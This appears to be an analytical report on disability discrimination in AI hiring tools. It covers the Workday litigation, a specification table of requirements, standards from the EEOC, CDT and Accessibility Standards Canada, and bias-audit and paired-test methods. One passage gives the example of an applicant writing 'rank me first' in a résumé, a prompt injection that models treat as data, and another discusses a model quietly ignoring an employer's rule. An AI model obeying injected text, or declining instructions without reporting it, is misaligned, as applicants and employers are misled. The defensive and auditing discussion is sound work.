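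The plaintiffs filed a new complaint on March 27. It alleged that Workday's tools used employment gaps, medical leave and patterns consistent with treatment and recovery, which are "commonly correlated" with conditions such as cancer and asthma. Under this proxy theory, software can disadvantage people with a disability without data that identifies them as disabled.

On June 22 Judge Lin allowed Hughes's claim to go ahead, without deciding whether an employment gap can legally stand in for a disability. Workday had argued that the proxy allegations went beyond the changes she had permitted in March, and she held that they did not. According to Duane Morris, Workday did not challenge whether the allegations were sufficient, so she did not need to rule on that. In the same order, she rejected two other additions because she had not authorised them: a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans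 and a theory that Workday was liable as an employer for its own hiring.

A ruling that Hughes's allegations were sufficient would have meant only that she could win if she proved them. She has to show that a tool scored her, that it scored her lower because of an employment gap or some other trace of her illness, and that she lost a job opportunity as a result. If she relies on Candidate Skills Match, Workday can respond that it describes the tool as comparing skills, with no mention of dates. Her lawyers would then need evidence that time away from work affects the score indirectly, for instance because she had fewer recent jobs from which the software could extract skills.

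Workday told HR Dive that its AI recruiting tools "are not trained to use — or even identify — protected characteristics" such as disability. This may be true, but it does not address the proxy theory, because a model can mark down a two-year employment gap without identifying the cancer that caused it. Workday would have a stronger response if it could show that adding a gap to an otherwise identical application doesn't change the score.

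### Was a given applicant scored at all?

On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to refuse to certify the proposed classes and to break up the age collective. The classes would cover race, sex, age and disability, and Workday says they would "sweep in millions of applicants" to hundreds of employers over six years. The company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge".

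Workday argues in part that the applicants had too little in common. The case concerns three features: Candidate Skills Match, Spotlight and Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters. Two companies built them and trained them on different data. Each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them, and its recruiters and managers then decide whom to reject. Workday therefore argues that a court could decide only job by job whether Workday had acted as an employer's agent.

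This argument is probably stronger for disability than for age. Every member of the age collective is at least 40, and an expert could in principle compare scores above and below that age. Disabled applicants have very different conditions, and a feature that disadvantages someone with a long employment gap may have no effect on a deaf applicant who has worked continuously. Lawyers might solve some of this by defining a narrower class, such as people who had a gap because of medical treatment and applied to employers that used the same feature. But they would have to identify those people, and résumés don't usually explain gaps.

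Workday also argues that for most of the 15,000 people in the age collective "there is no evidence" that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. According to Bot Mutiny, the applicants' statements cover 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and nearly 500 that had not, so only about 18 percent of these employers could have used the features on anyone. A person who applied to ten of them at random would have had about an 87 percent chance of reaching at least one that had enabled a feature, but could not have known which one. That employer might also have used the feature for only some vacancies.

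The employer knows which features it enabled, and Workday presumably has records of the scores, but a rejection email gives the applicant neither. Court rules can force both companies to hand over documents, but collecting them from hundreds of employers that are not defendants is expensive. A fast rejection at night suggests automation, but an employer's own knockout rule would produce the same email without any AI.

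Workday also points out that the applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, whether or not an employer had enabled a feature. They could have reported this even if the features hurt their chances. Suppose a feature halves an applicant's chance of an interview from 4 percent to 2 percent, and she applies to 25 employers with it and 25 without it. There is a 22 percent chance that she gets no interview from either group (0.96^25 × 0.98^25). People who join a lawsuit about rejections are also likely to have had no success with any employer. A reliable comparison would need the scores and outcomes of all applicants, including the successful ones.

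The plaintiffs still have to produce that comparison, and they have had trouble doing so. Workday argues that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained doesn't include it, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. Data on disability would be even harder to find. Judge Lin has set a hearing on both motions for March 9, 2027. If she rules for Workday, the named plaintiffs, including Hughes, could normally continue with their own claims, but the thousands who joined the age collective would have to sue separately or drop their claims.

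No court has yet decided whether any of Workday's tools discriminates against anyone.

Another lawsuit could make it easier for applicants to find out what software did with their applications. Job seekers in California are suing Eightfold AI, accusing it of secretly compiling reports on applicants from unverified outside sources and ranking them by "likelihood of success". They rely on background-check laws, which let people see reports about themselves and dispute errors. If those laws apply, a rejected applicant could ask for her report and learn whether she was scored, without having to prove discrimination first. Some new state laws on automated hiring may also help, since a notice that an employer used a tool would at least tell her whether she has a score to ask about.

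## Writing the required behaviour as a specification

A court decides after a rejection whether an employer's screening was lawful, but developers need to know beforehand what to build. An instruction such as "do not discriminate against disabled applicants" gives them little guidance, because software usually can't identify who is disabled or why somebody scored badly.

A specification breaks that aim into requirements, each with a trigger, a required action, a forbidden action and a responsible party. The trigger has to be something the software can detect. For example, it can be "a gap of any length" but not "a gap caused by illness", because résumés rarely explain gaps.

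### Eight requirements

Some of the requirements in this table go further than federal law. For example, the ADA doesn't require employers to explain rejections, and it rarely protects a carer from a rule against employment gaps.

| Subject | Trigger | Required | Forbidden | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment gaps | Dates show a gap or no recent job | Assess the skills and licences the job needs | Rejecting or marking down anyone for the gap alone | Employer sets criteria; vendor blocks gap rules |
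| Missing or unusual data | Software can't read or reliably score something | Report "not scored" and send the file to a person before shortlisting | Entering a zero or a guess | Vendor builds the abstention; employer reviews files |
| Disability cues | An application mentions a disability, or the applicant declines to disclose | Give the same score as without that information | Any change in score, rank or summary | Vendor |
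| Indirect requests | An applicant links a problem with the process to their health, in any words | Notify a named person and confirm this to the applicant | Treating it as a technical fault, or insisting on a form first | Vendor detects; employer responds |
| Time limits | The system records a request | Stop the timer, the deadline and any pending score or rejection | Filling the last interview place before settling the request | Vendor stops the clock; employer keeps a place open |
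| Medical information | An applicant mentions their health or a gap | Explain how to ask for a change to the process | Asking about a diagnosis, treatment or the reason for a gap | Vendor for software; employer for staff |
| Equal standing | An applicant receives an accommodation or opts out | Put the result on the common list before anyone chooses | Counting a skipped test as zero, or labelling the applicant | Vendor for scoring; employer for timing |
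| Explanation and correction | A score or rule contributes to a rejection | Name the stage, the criterion and the information used, and accept corrections while the job is open | Giving only a generic reason or a bare score | Employer, with data from the vendor |

The ban on employment-gap rules must also cover rewordings such as "continuously employed for the last three years". Otherwise a recruiter whose rule is blocked will try another phrase.

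The specification should define "unusual" in terms a developer can measure. A vendor could require the program to abstain when the parser fails to read a field that affects the score, or when speech recognition assigns a transcript a low confidence score. Career changers are harder to detect, because a matching program may give a former nurse a low score without indicating that the score is uncertain. An employer should also have someone read a random sample of the low-scoring files.

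One message can trigger several requirements. If an applicant writes, "I use a screen reader and your practice test won't load," her message should change how she takes the test but not how the system scores her application. The simplest way to do this is to use two programs, one that looks for requests in messages and one that scores applications without receiving the messages.

While the clock is stopped, an applicant could look up the answer to the question on her screen, so the software should hide that question and give her a different one when she resumes. The employer also needs a deadline for its reply, perhaps two working days, so that a request doesn't hold up the vacancy for weeks.

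An explanation is useful if the applicant can act on it. Suppose the software rejects a cook because its parser missed the food-safety certificate listed on her résumé. She can point out the error if the employer tells her that the software found no certificate, but not if it tells her only that her match score was 48.

### What existing texts require

Three texts, none of them binding on US employers, cover many of the same topics. The first is the set of "promising practices" in the EEOC's withdrawn 2022 document. *Civil Rights Standards for 21st Century Employment Selection Procedures* (2022) is a proposal for legislation from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an advocacy group. *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) is a voluntary national standard from Accessibility Standards Canada.

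| Subject | EEOC | CDT | Accessibility Standards Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment gaps | An example of possible screen-out, but no rule | Covered only through general rules on proxies and adverse impact | Covered only through a general rule on biased proxies |
| Missing or unusual data | No rule on abstention | Human review when a candidate raises a concern | Some statistical outliers should not face AI-assisted decisions |
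| Disability cues | General ban on screen-out | Ban on using protected attributes, with a narrow exception | General ban on negative bias |
| Indirect requests | No special words needed | A "meaningful opportunity" to ask | No specific rule |
| Time limits | Prompt response | A person reviews the request before the decision is final | Alternatives must be timely |
| Medical information | No disability-related questions before an offer, except to support a request | No specific rule | No specific rule |
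| Equal standing | Equal consideration | "Equal footing" after an opt-out | Equivalent availability, timeliness, cost and convenience |
| Explanation and correction | Description of the tool in advance | Explanation afterwards and a chance to correct | Ways to correct, contest or reverse a decision |

The EEOC's list is most useful to someone buying software. It suggests asking the vendor whether any trait the tool measures correlates with particular disabilities, and which disabilities the vendor can't supply an accessible format for. But it doesn't specify what the software should do instead of rejecting an applicant with a gap, or how soon counts as "promptly".

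CDT's proposal is closer to something a developer could build. An employer would have to explain which factors led to a rejection, let the candidate challenge them, and assign a person to review the challenge before making the decision final. It would also have to keep records of requests and replies for at least five years. But CDT allows "a reasonable amount of time" for the review and leaves a government agency to define how thorough the review must be.

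CDT's definition of a proxy covers a neutral fact only if it predicts a protected attribute so well that using it has "substantially the same practical effect" as using the attribute itself. An employment gap would probably not qualify in the invented pool of 1,000 applicants, where only 40 of the 175 people with long gaps were disabled and 60 disabled applicants had no such gap. The employer would still have to justify the gap filter under CDT's separate rule on adverse impact, so a developer who blocked only proxies could leave an unlawful filter running.

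The Canadian standard best explains why atypical candidates need separate treatment. It defines "statistical discrimination" as the harm that statistical reasoning does to people far from the average in the data, and notes that proportional representation doesn't remove this harm. Organisations that adopt the standard must get disabled people's informed consent and offer them an equivalent alternative before subjecting them to AI-assisted decisions. Employers usually can't tell which applicants are disabled, so in practice they would have to offer everyone the choice. The standard doesn't specify how far from average someone must be before software should leave them unscored.

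Disability:IN's *Disability Inclusive AI* (2026) tells companies to ask whether a system screens out candidates because of "gaps, speed, communication style, or non linear career paths", but it doesn't give a pass mark.

The AI & Inclusive Hiring Framework is less specific than any of these. The Department of Labor announced it in September 2024 and funded its publisher, the Partnership on Employment & Accessible Technology (PEAT). *Navigating Inclusion* (2024), NILG's slides from a webinar for employers, lists the framework's ten focus areas, which include working with vendors, providing accommodations and ensuring human oversight. Employers can adopt these practices voluntarily and at their own pace, so a company could follow the framework for years without letting anyone appeal. The department's announcement now carries a notice that older releases may not reflect current policy.

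In *DOL Issues “AI & Inclusive Hiring Framework” Through Non-Governmental Organization*, Kelley, Wang and O’Brien, three lawyers at Littler, doubted that the framework was practical. They pointed out that it relies heavily on outside auditors, although there are no agreed standards for auditing AI, least of all for disability discrimination. They also objected that it refers employers to CDT's proposal, which CDT wrote as model legislation rather than practical guidance. The first criticism is sound, but the second is weaker because CDT's text specifies what an employer should do more precisely than a list of focus areas can.

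### The rules of model developers

A vendor that builds on a general language model also depends on the rules set by the model's developer. In its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells models to obey users and the companies that build products on them, except for specific categories of instruction that require a refusal or a safer answer. According to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, an earlier version listed compliance with applicable laws among its platform-wide rules. But OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* conceded that legality often depends on context, such as where the people involved are. The legality of a gap rule also depends on the job, which the model may know very little about.

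Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says that its model, Claude, should generally follow an unexplained instruction from a business customer, called an operator, if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it. The more harm the instruction could do, the less benefit of the doubt the operator gets. Whatever the operator's instructions, Claude should by default never facilitate "clearly illegal actions against users", including illegal discrimination.

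An applicant talking to a recruitment chatbot is a user, so this protection applies to her. If a recruiter uploads 500 résumés, the recruiter is the user and the applicants are third parties. Claude should still consider their interests, but the explicit protection for users doesn't cover them. Even when the applicant is the user, a rule about employment gaps may not be "clearly" illegal, because an employer can sometimes justify one.

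Anthropic also treats instructions inside a document as information, not commands. This is sensible, since an applicant could otherwise get ranked first by writing "rank me first" in her résumé. But a cover letter may also contain a request such as "my tremor means I will need a longer test", which a hiring system has to forward even though the model should not obey it.

By accepting Anthropic's usage policies, operators take on responsibility for using Claude appropriately on their platforms. A vendor therefore can't assume that the model will supply hiring rules the vendor hasn't written.

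### An employer orders a gap rule

If a recruiter types, "Reject anyone with an employment gap over six months," a screening system that met the eight requirements would not comply. A general-purpose model reasonably could, because the instruction has a plausible business purpose and most of the people it affects have no disability claim.

Claude should assess every applicant on the other criteria, reject nobody for an employment gap, and report that it didn't apply the gap rule. If it ignored the rule without saying so, the employer would wrongly believe the filter was working. Under its constitution, Claude should be open about declining part of a task, but in an automated pipeline its reply may go unread. The vendor should therefore catch the rule on the settings page when the recruiter tries to save it.

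The message to the employer could read, "We have not applied the six-month rule. It would reject 175 of your 1,000 applicants, and some of their gaps may result from a disability. If the job needs a current skill or licence, we will check every applicant for it once you tell us which one."

An employer that stops automatically rejecting applicants for long employment gaps keeps its standard and loses only an indirect way of measuring it. Some employers will still insist on the rule, and can argue that setting standards is their business. If such an employer has evidence that time away harms performance in this job, and no direct check exists, the vendor could let the system flag long gaps for a person to consider, but it still shouldn't automate the rejection.

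The application page should tell all applicants that a gap won't disqualify them and that they don't need to explain one. Applicants don't need to hear about the blocked rule.

### An applicant volunteers a diagnosis

An applicant tells the chatbot, "I didn't work in 2024 because I was in hospital with bipolar disorder." The chatbot now has medical information, although it did not ask an unlawful question.

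The chatbot should ask nothing more about the applicant's illness and keep the sentence mentioning it out of her score, her summary and the recruiter's copy of the chat. It could reply, "Thank you. You don't need to explain time away from work, and it won't affect your score. We won't show the recruiter what you wrote about your health. If a medical condition makes any part of our hiring process difficult, you can ask us for a change here." The vendor must make sure this is all true before the chatbot sends it.

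Her message explains a past absence, so it isn't a request for accommodation. If she added that she still can't concentrate for more than an hour, and the next stage was a two-hour test, the system should treat the message as a request and notify the person who handles accommodations. Otherwise, the employer's staff only need to know that the system has moved some medical information to a restricted file.

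A diagnosis in a cover letter is harder to handle, because the applicant may want the hiring manager to read it. They may believe that an unexplained gap in employment looks worse than an illness. The system could show every applicant the version the recruiter will receive, with health details removed, and let them restore any of those details. Removal is the better default because disclosing a disability can put employers off, but applicants should make the final choice.

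The system also shouldn't infer from a diagnosis whether an applicant can do the job. If an applicant for a delivery driver job mentions epilepsy, the system should check whether she holds a valid licence, as it does for everyone else.

### The job requires an ability the applicant seems to lack

An emergency call centre needs staff who can take down addresses accurately over the phone. Its test plays 20 recorded calls, and applicants must get 18 addresses right. One applicant, who has hearing loss that she hasn't mentioned, gets 14.

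The system can't determine why the applicant failed the test, so it should treat her like anyone else who scores below the pass mark. It should tell her the score, the pass mark and the reason for the test, and explain how to ask for another format if a medical condition affected the result. It should then wait a few days before making the rejection final.

She replies that the test didn't work with her usual headset, which sends sound straight to her hearing aids. The system puts her rejection on hold and sends the accommodation staff this message: "The applicant asks to repeat the test with her own headset. Please use new recordings and check whether staff may use this equipment on calls." The recruiter sees only that one result is pending.

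If she now gets 19 right, her score goes on the list without a label. If she gets 15, a person should consider whether other equipment, such as live captions, would help. If nothing would, the employer may reject her. It doesn't have to lower the pass mark or give her calls to a colleague. It should tell her that she recorded 15 addresses correctly and that the job requires 18.

The employer also has to be right about what the job requires. The EEOC described a chatbot that rejects cashier applicants who can't stand for long periods. A wheelchair user might be able to do the job at a lowered cash register, because a cashier's duty is to serve customers and standing is only one way to do it. In the call centre, the duty is to record addresses, whether or not the worker uses equipment to hear them. The employer should also check the pass mark by giving the test to its current staff. If good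 call handlers average 16, the job does not require a mark of 18.

CDT's definition of essential functions would be stricter than the ADA's. Employers would need objective evidence that a function is essential, such as the time workers spend on it, and could not rely on their judgement and job descriptions alone. The definition also excludes conditions unrelated to the work, such as being available for every shift. That would help an applicant whose treatment rules out nights, but a call centre that must answer phones overnight would have good reason to object.

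### Hiding disability information or adjusting for it

Some designers would prefer not to give screening software any information about disability, since a model can't respond to information it doesn't receive. Applicants also wouldn't have to trust an employer's promise to ignore it.

The opposing view is that hiding a disability does not correct any error the disability has already caused. If a timed test has understated what a disabled candidate knows, deleting her disability from the record leaves the low score in place.

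Much of this disagreement disappears once the employer separates setting up the test from scoring applicants. The scoring model shouldn't receive any mention of a disability from a résumé, but the employer may need that information to choose and set up a fair test. The employer can then hide it from whoever scores and ranks the result.

Whether to correct scores by formula, as Arctic Shores does for some candidates, is still disputed. A correction takes seconds, while a new test could take weeks to arrange, so a correction is useful when a job is about to close. But the Canadian standard's point about outliers also applies within a disability group, so adapting the test to the individual is safer when there is time.

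Checking whether the system works still takes some disability data. Accessibility Standards Canada requires organisations to report the system's performance separately for disabled people, but warns that this data can easily identify individuals and so needs extra protection.

### Fixed rules or judgement

A fixed rule is easy to test, applicants can rely on it, and an employer in a hurry can't argue its way around it. Accessibility Standards Canada accepts that precise, testable specifications best support compliance, but it chose to emphasise processes and outcomes because disabled people's needs vary so much and AI keeps changing. In a statement quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude’s ‘Constitution’ in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns*, Anthropic similarly argued that to handle new situations well, its models need to apply broad principles "rather than mechanically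 following specific rules".

Relying on judgement has a drawback for applicants, because two people with the same problem may get different answers and neither can find out why. A reasonable way to choose between judgement and a fixed rule is to consider how much harm a mistake would do. A fixed rule works well for stopping a timer, because stopping it for someone who didn't need it wastes only a few minutes. A person should decide whether a spoken exercise measures the same skill as a written test, because that takes knowledge of the job.

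Fixed rules should also go in ordinary program code wherever possible, rather than in a model's instructions, which models don't always follow. *SpecEval* (2025) audited how well models follow their developers' published specifications and reported significant gaps, and written instructions reduced GPT-4's disability bias only for some conditions. A model may still have to recognise that a message is a request for accommodation, but conventional software can then stop the timer every time.

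### When software should decline to score

Software that often declines to score applicants and leaves them to human reviewers protects people it would misjudge, but this takes staff time and makes those applicants wait. Human reviewers also make mistakes, and some are prejudiced. Scoring everyone gives all applicants a quick answer by the same method, and it avoids a separate pile that recruiters may come to see as the problem cases.

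The best confidence cut-off for abstaining depends on how the software's errors compare with the reviewers'. Suppose the software's confidence is lowest for 100 qualified applicants and it would wrongly reject 40 of them, while reviewers would wrongly reject 15. At six minutes a file, abstaining and sending these files to reviewers takes ten hours and prevents 25 mistaken rejections. Suppose the software's confidence is slightly low for another 500 and it would wrongly reject 60, but tired reviewers would reject 75. Abstaining on these as well would take 50 more hours and lead to 15 more mistaken rejections.

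Those averages could still hide the useless transcripts of a few deaf applicants among the 500. The vendor should set separate triggers for known failures, such as an unreadable transcript, instead of relying on one overall measure of confidence.

An employer can reduce the stigma by adding randomly chosen scored files to the review pile, with the scores removed. If it added 100 of them to the first 100, a reviewer couldn't tell which half of the pile had been chosen at random. Reviewing them would take another ten hours but would also show how often reviewers and software disagree about ordinary applicants.

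### Who should carry the duty

Putting duties on the model has a clear advantage because the model processes every instruction, including a discriminatory rule that a recruiter adds outside working hours. But it may have no information about the job, and it can't hold an interview place open. A model that refused every questionable criterion would also block lawful ones, such as a requirement for a current nursing licence.

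A vendor can fix a fault once for hundreds of customers, and only the vendor can change how its product handles an unreadable résumé. Employers know what the job involves, choose whom to hire and already have legal duties to applicants, but many cannot inspect the software they buy.

CDT would make vendors and employers jointly and severally liable for discrimination, so an applicant who won could collect all her damages from either. She wouldn't have to work out which company's mistake led to her rejection, and neither could avoid liability by blaming the other. A vendor could fairly object that it might have to pay for an employer's misuse of a sound product. CDT would exempt employers with fewer than 15 full-time workers from liability for the wrongs of a vendor that knowingly sold them the tool.

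Under current law, an employer and its vendor can specify by contract who must act on each requirement and what records they must keep, but the employer still has its own duties under the ADA.

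## Testing whether a system behaves as specified

An employer that has written down how its screening system should behave still has to test whether it behaves that way. The usual test is a bias audit, which compares the pass rates of different groups. These audits can reveal large differences by race or sex, but they miss most of what goes wrong for disabled applicants and other atypical candidates.

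### Why a ratio audit misses the problem

Suppose 85 percent of qualified applicants without disabilities pass a test, compared with 75 percent of qualified disabled applicants. The ratio is 0.88, above the four-fifths threshold, so an auditor using that rule would report no problem, even though the test rejected a quarter of the disabled applicants who could do the job.

Most employers couldn't calculate this ratio. A comment in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* points out that disability is hard to estimate from limited information and that people may not be comfortable disclosing it.

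Even if every applicant disclosed any disability, "disabled" would be a poor category for an audit. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) explains that parity for a group doesn't guarantee parity for the smaller groups within it, so an auditor who combines blind, deaf and depressed applicants could miss a test that excludes nearly every blind person. If the auditor separates them, the groups may be too small to show a pattern, because disability has so many forms and degrees, as *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (2018) argues.

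Suppose deaf applicants pass at 75 percent and everyone else at 85 percent. Even with thousands of other applicants for comparison, an auditor would need about 115 deaf applicants to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. An employer with ten deaf applicants a year would need more than 11 years to reach that number. *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis* (2026) proposes measuring bias by the sample size needed to detect it, since this shows how long people can use an algorithm before its bias becomes detectable. A serious fault that affects people with a rare condition can look mild by that measure because so few of them apply that it takes years to detect.

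The audits that New York City requires don't have to cover disability. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) requires auditors to compare selection rates by sex and by the race and ethnicity categories in the EEO-1, a federal workforce report. The department describes this as a minimum, so an auditor could add disability. But the audit can't use inferred demographic data, and it may leave out any category that makes up less than 2 percent of the total. The law doesn't require an employer to act on a bad result, although other discrimination laws may.

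The categories may need a new source. In July 2026 the EEOC voted to publish a proposal to end the workforce reports, according to Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports*.

### Tools that pass overall but fail for particular jobs

The Rules of the City of New York include an example in which a vendor combines data from several employers. The vendor's tool selects 48 percent of men and 47 percent of women, a ratio of 0.979. A combined figure like this can hide large differences between jobs.

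*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports such differences in data from pymetrics, a vendor of game-based tests. The paper analyses about 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Overall, pymetrics recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90.

The researchers then examined each position separately. They counted a position as having an adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. After correcting for the number of tests, they found an adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.62 percent of the positions they could test. About a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to these positions.

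The study covers race, not disability, and its data end in 2022. The researchers also had no independent measure of who could do the jobs, so they couldn't determine whether the models were valid or the disparities unlawful. But the study shows how scarce the data for this kind of test can be. Only 772 positions had enough Black applicants who had stated their race, and far fewer would have enough applicants who had disclosed a particular disability.

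It also raises a concern about disability that the researchers didn't test. Pymetrics stored applicants' game results and reused them for 330 days. If a tremor slowed an applicant down in January, those results could count against her at other employers until late November. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4 percent were recommended for none, more than chance would predict.

The researchers had pymetrics run 939 applicants' stored game results through 495 models. A vendor could use the same method to test the effects of a disability such as a tremor by adding a fifth of a second to every recorded key press, scoring the games again and checking which employers' models change their recommendations. This wouldn't reproduce some effects of a tremor, such as fatigue, but it would require no data from disabled applicants.

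Analyzing each stage of hiring separately can matter as much as analyzing each type of job separately. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examined a public employment agency in Barcelona, where women made up 51.5 percent of registered job seekers and 49.8 percent of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the ratio for shortlisting was 0.758 for full-time jobs and 0.786 for jobs with mid-range salaries.

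### Paired tests

In a paired test, an auditor submits two applications that differ in one feature and records what happens to each. She writes both applications, so she doesn't need to know which real applicants are disabled.

Suppose she submits 400 pairs in which only one version mentions a disability.

| Invented results | Disabled version advances | Disabled version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Other version advances | 250 | 22 |
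| Other version rejected | 8 | 120 |

Of the 400 pairs, 370 had the same outcome for both versions. In the remaining 30, the software rejected only the version with a disability 22 times and only the other version 8 times. The difference in rejection rates is (22 − 8) ÷ 400, or 3.5 percentage points.

If the software had no preference, the 30 pairs should split roughly evenly. McNemar's test measures how uneven the split is. Its statistic is (22 − 8)² ÷ (22 + 8), or about 6.5. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 1 percent of the time (p ≈ 0.01). *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* used a more cautious version that subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, which gives 5.6 here (p ≈ 0.018).

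A ratio audit of the same applications would find nothing wrong, because the versions that indicate a disability advance 64.5 percent of the time and the others 68 percent, a ratio of 0.95.

The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 6.2 points, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction. With 400 pairs, an auditor would have a fair chance of missing a true gap of 3.5 points. She would need about 480 pairs for an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

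The eight pairs that favoured the disabled version also count as failures if the specification says that mentioning a disability must not change the result. Under that rule, software that changes 15 results in each direction fails 30 times, even though its net gap is zero. Some changes may be random, so the auditor should also submit pairs of identical applications. If 12 of 400 identical pairs get different outcomes, inconsistency probably explains some of the 30 differences in the original test, but not why they split 22 to 8.

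These calculations assume that the pairs are independent. If the auditor writes 40 résumés and sends each to ten jobs, one strange résumé could affect ten pairs. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* reused job postings, so it resampled whole postings to calculate the margin of error.

Testing several conditions also increases the risk of a false alarm. With six conditions, a simple correction divides the usual 5 percent threshold by six, to about 0.8 percent. The hypothetical result, at 1.1 percent, would no longer count as significant. The auditor should then test that condition again with new pairs, because a result that narrowly misses the threshold doesn't show that the software is safe.

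Software that screens poorly can also look fair in a paired test. If it advances everyone, or ignores most of the résumé, it will treat both versions the same. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) calls this an "illusion of neutrality". To check for it, the auditor can add pairs in which one applicant lacks a licence that the job requires. If the software treats these two applicants the same, its equal treatment of disabled applicants is weak evidence that it is fair.

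### Changing only one thing

It is hard to add an employment gap to an application without changing anything else. If an applicant graduated in 2014 and has worked ever since, giving her a two-year gap also removes two years of experience. The auditor could restore the experience by moving her graduation to 2012, but then she would seem two years older. The best solution is to test both versions. If the software scores both lower than the original, the gap is the likely cause.

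If one version of a cover letter includes a sentence about a disability, the other needs a neutral sentence of about the same length. The auditor should submit the two applications separately, in random order and under different names, because a system that detects duplicates might reject the second one. She should also swap the names between versions in half of the pairs, so that any preference for one name cancels out.

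An audit's results also depend on which jobs it tests. Wang and colleagues found that language models penalised disabled candidates more in occupations where disabled workers are more common. An audit limited to software engineers could therefore underestimate the penalty at a retailer or a cleaning company.

An employer can use a similar method to find real applicants who deserve another look. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a procedure that changes a protected feature in a person's record, checks whether the decision changes, and ranks cases for human review. Its two real datasets concern income and reoffending, not hiring, and résumés usually have no disability field to change. But an employer could copy each rejected résumé that has an employment gap, close the gap, and score the copy. A recruiter should then review anyone who would have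 passed without the gap.

### Testing whether software recognises a request

To test a chatbot that handles accommodation requests, the tester writes a set of messages, labels the correct response to each, and sends them to the chatbot. The set should include late requests, requests made by someone other than the applicant, and messages that only look like requests.

| Kind of message | Invented example | Correct response |
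|---|---|---|
| Direct request | "I'm deaf and need captions for the interview." | Accommodation process |
| Indirect request | "With my arthritis, the timer runs out before I can finish typing." | Accommodation process |
| Request from someone else | "I'm Sam's job coach. His injury means he can't use a mouse." | Accommodation process |
| Late request | "I failed yesterday, but my screen reader skipped half the questions." | Accommodation process |
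| Unclear message | "I need more time for the test." | Explain how to ask for an accommodation |
| Look-alike | "My laptop froze and the timer kept running." | Technical support |
| Look-alike | "I handled accommodation requests in my last job." | Ordinary reply |

The tester should report misses and false alarms separately. Suppose 1,000 messages arrive in a week and 20 of them are requests for accommodation. Software that never recognises a request would still classify 98 percent of the messages correctly. If the software catches all 20 but wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest, staff have to read 49 extra messages, which is a small amount of work to avoid missing a request.

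A perfect score on 300 test requests doesn't prove that the software never misses one. Software with a true miss rate of 1 percent would still catch all 300 about 5 percent of the time (0.99^300). If only 20 of the 300 were late requests, then by the same calculation the miss rate for late requests could be as high as 14 percent. A tester worried about late requests needs to write many more of them.

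The test messages should resemble what applicants send, including spelling mistakes and dictation errors. Disabled people should help write them, because a developer may think only of requests that contain words such as "disability". The vendor shouldn't see the whole set, or it could adjust the software to recognise those messages and little else.

For each request, the tester also has to check that the timer stopped and that the notice reached somebody who reads it.

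### Trials with disabled testers

The employer needs people who use screen readers every day to go through the entire process, from opening the job advertisement to receiving a result, because message tests can't reveal that a screen reader gets stuck on the third page of a form. The EEOC listed user testing among its promising practices in 2022. In research by the American Foundation for the Blind, about a third of participants reported difficulty accessing job applications and screening assessments.

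In *Screened Out*, Luria, Scherer and colleagues (2024) had disabled people complete digital hiring assessments. The 17 participants were 11 hourly workers and six lawyers or law students, according to *Disqualified by Disability*, A11y Paradise's summary of the research. They took up to eight simulated assessments on commercial test-preparation sites that imitate employers' tools, then gave hour-long interviews. This method can identify and explain barriers, but the sample is too small to estimate how common they are, and a practice site may differ from the product an employer uses.

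An employer can test its own system with people who use screen readers. If a barrier affects one in five of these users, a trial with five of them has a 67 percent chance of finding it, and a trial with ten has an 89 percent chance. The employer should pay the testers and have them use their own equipment and settings, since a developer who switches on a screen reader for an afternoon won't use it the way a blind applicant does.

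The trial should also check whether the scores are accurate. Each tester could take the online test and also answer a different set of equally difficult questions aloud, with no time limit. If someone gets 90 percent aloud and 60 percent online, the online format is probably lowering their score. Half of the testers should take the online test first, because practice may improve the second result.

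Some testers should ask for an accommodation partway through without using the official form. The employer can then check whether the alternative test arrives in time and whether the result appears on the same list as everyone else's. The trial should continue through the ranking stage, because the ranking program might count the skipped original test as zero.

### Test applications in the live system

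A vendor's demonstration site may work correctly while the employer's live system rejects people because of a setting that a recruiter changed last week, so the employer should regularly send invented applications through the live system. One could come from a well-qualified applicant with a two-year employment gap, another could include a résumé that the parser can't read, and a third could come from an applicant who asks for more time on a test at 6 p.m. the day before it closes.

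The employer has to decide the right outcome for each test application before submitting it. For the unreadable résumé, the tester needs to confirm that the software reports it couldn't score the application and that a recruiter opens the file before the shortlist closes.

Test applications must not take interviews away from real applicants. Somebody outside the hiring team should keep a list of the test applications, remove them before recruiters send invitations and exclude them from the employer's statistics. Recruiters should know that the employer sends test applications, though not which ones they are. Researchers who send fictitious résumés to other companies face a stronger objection, because those companies haven't agreed to the deception.

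Twenty test applications a week would have an 88 percent chance of triggering a fault that affects one in ten applications, but only an 18 percent chance of triggering one that affects one in 100. Live tests are therefore better at catching broken settings than rare errors.

### Monitoring real applicants

Invented applicants never give up in frustration or take another job while they wait, so the employer also has to monitor real ones.

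| Measure | What to count | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Time to accommodate | Days from the applicant's first message to a working alternative | Requests still open when the employer fills the job |
| Completion | Share of people who start each stage and finish it | Many people leave after opening the accommodation page |
| Pass rate after an accommodation or opt-out | Share of these applicants who reach the next stage | A much lower rate than other applicants' across many vacancies |

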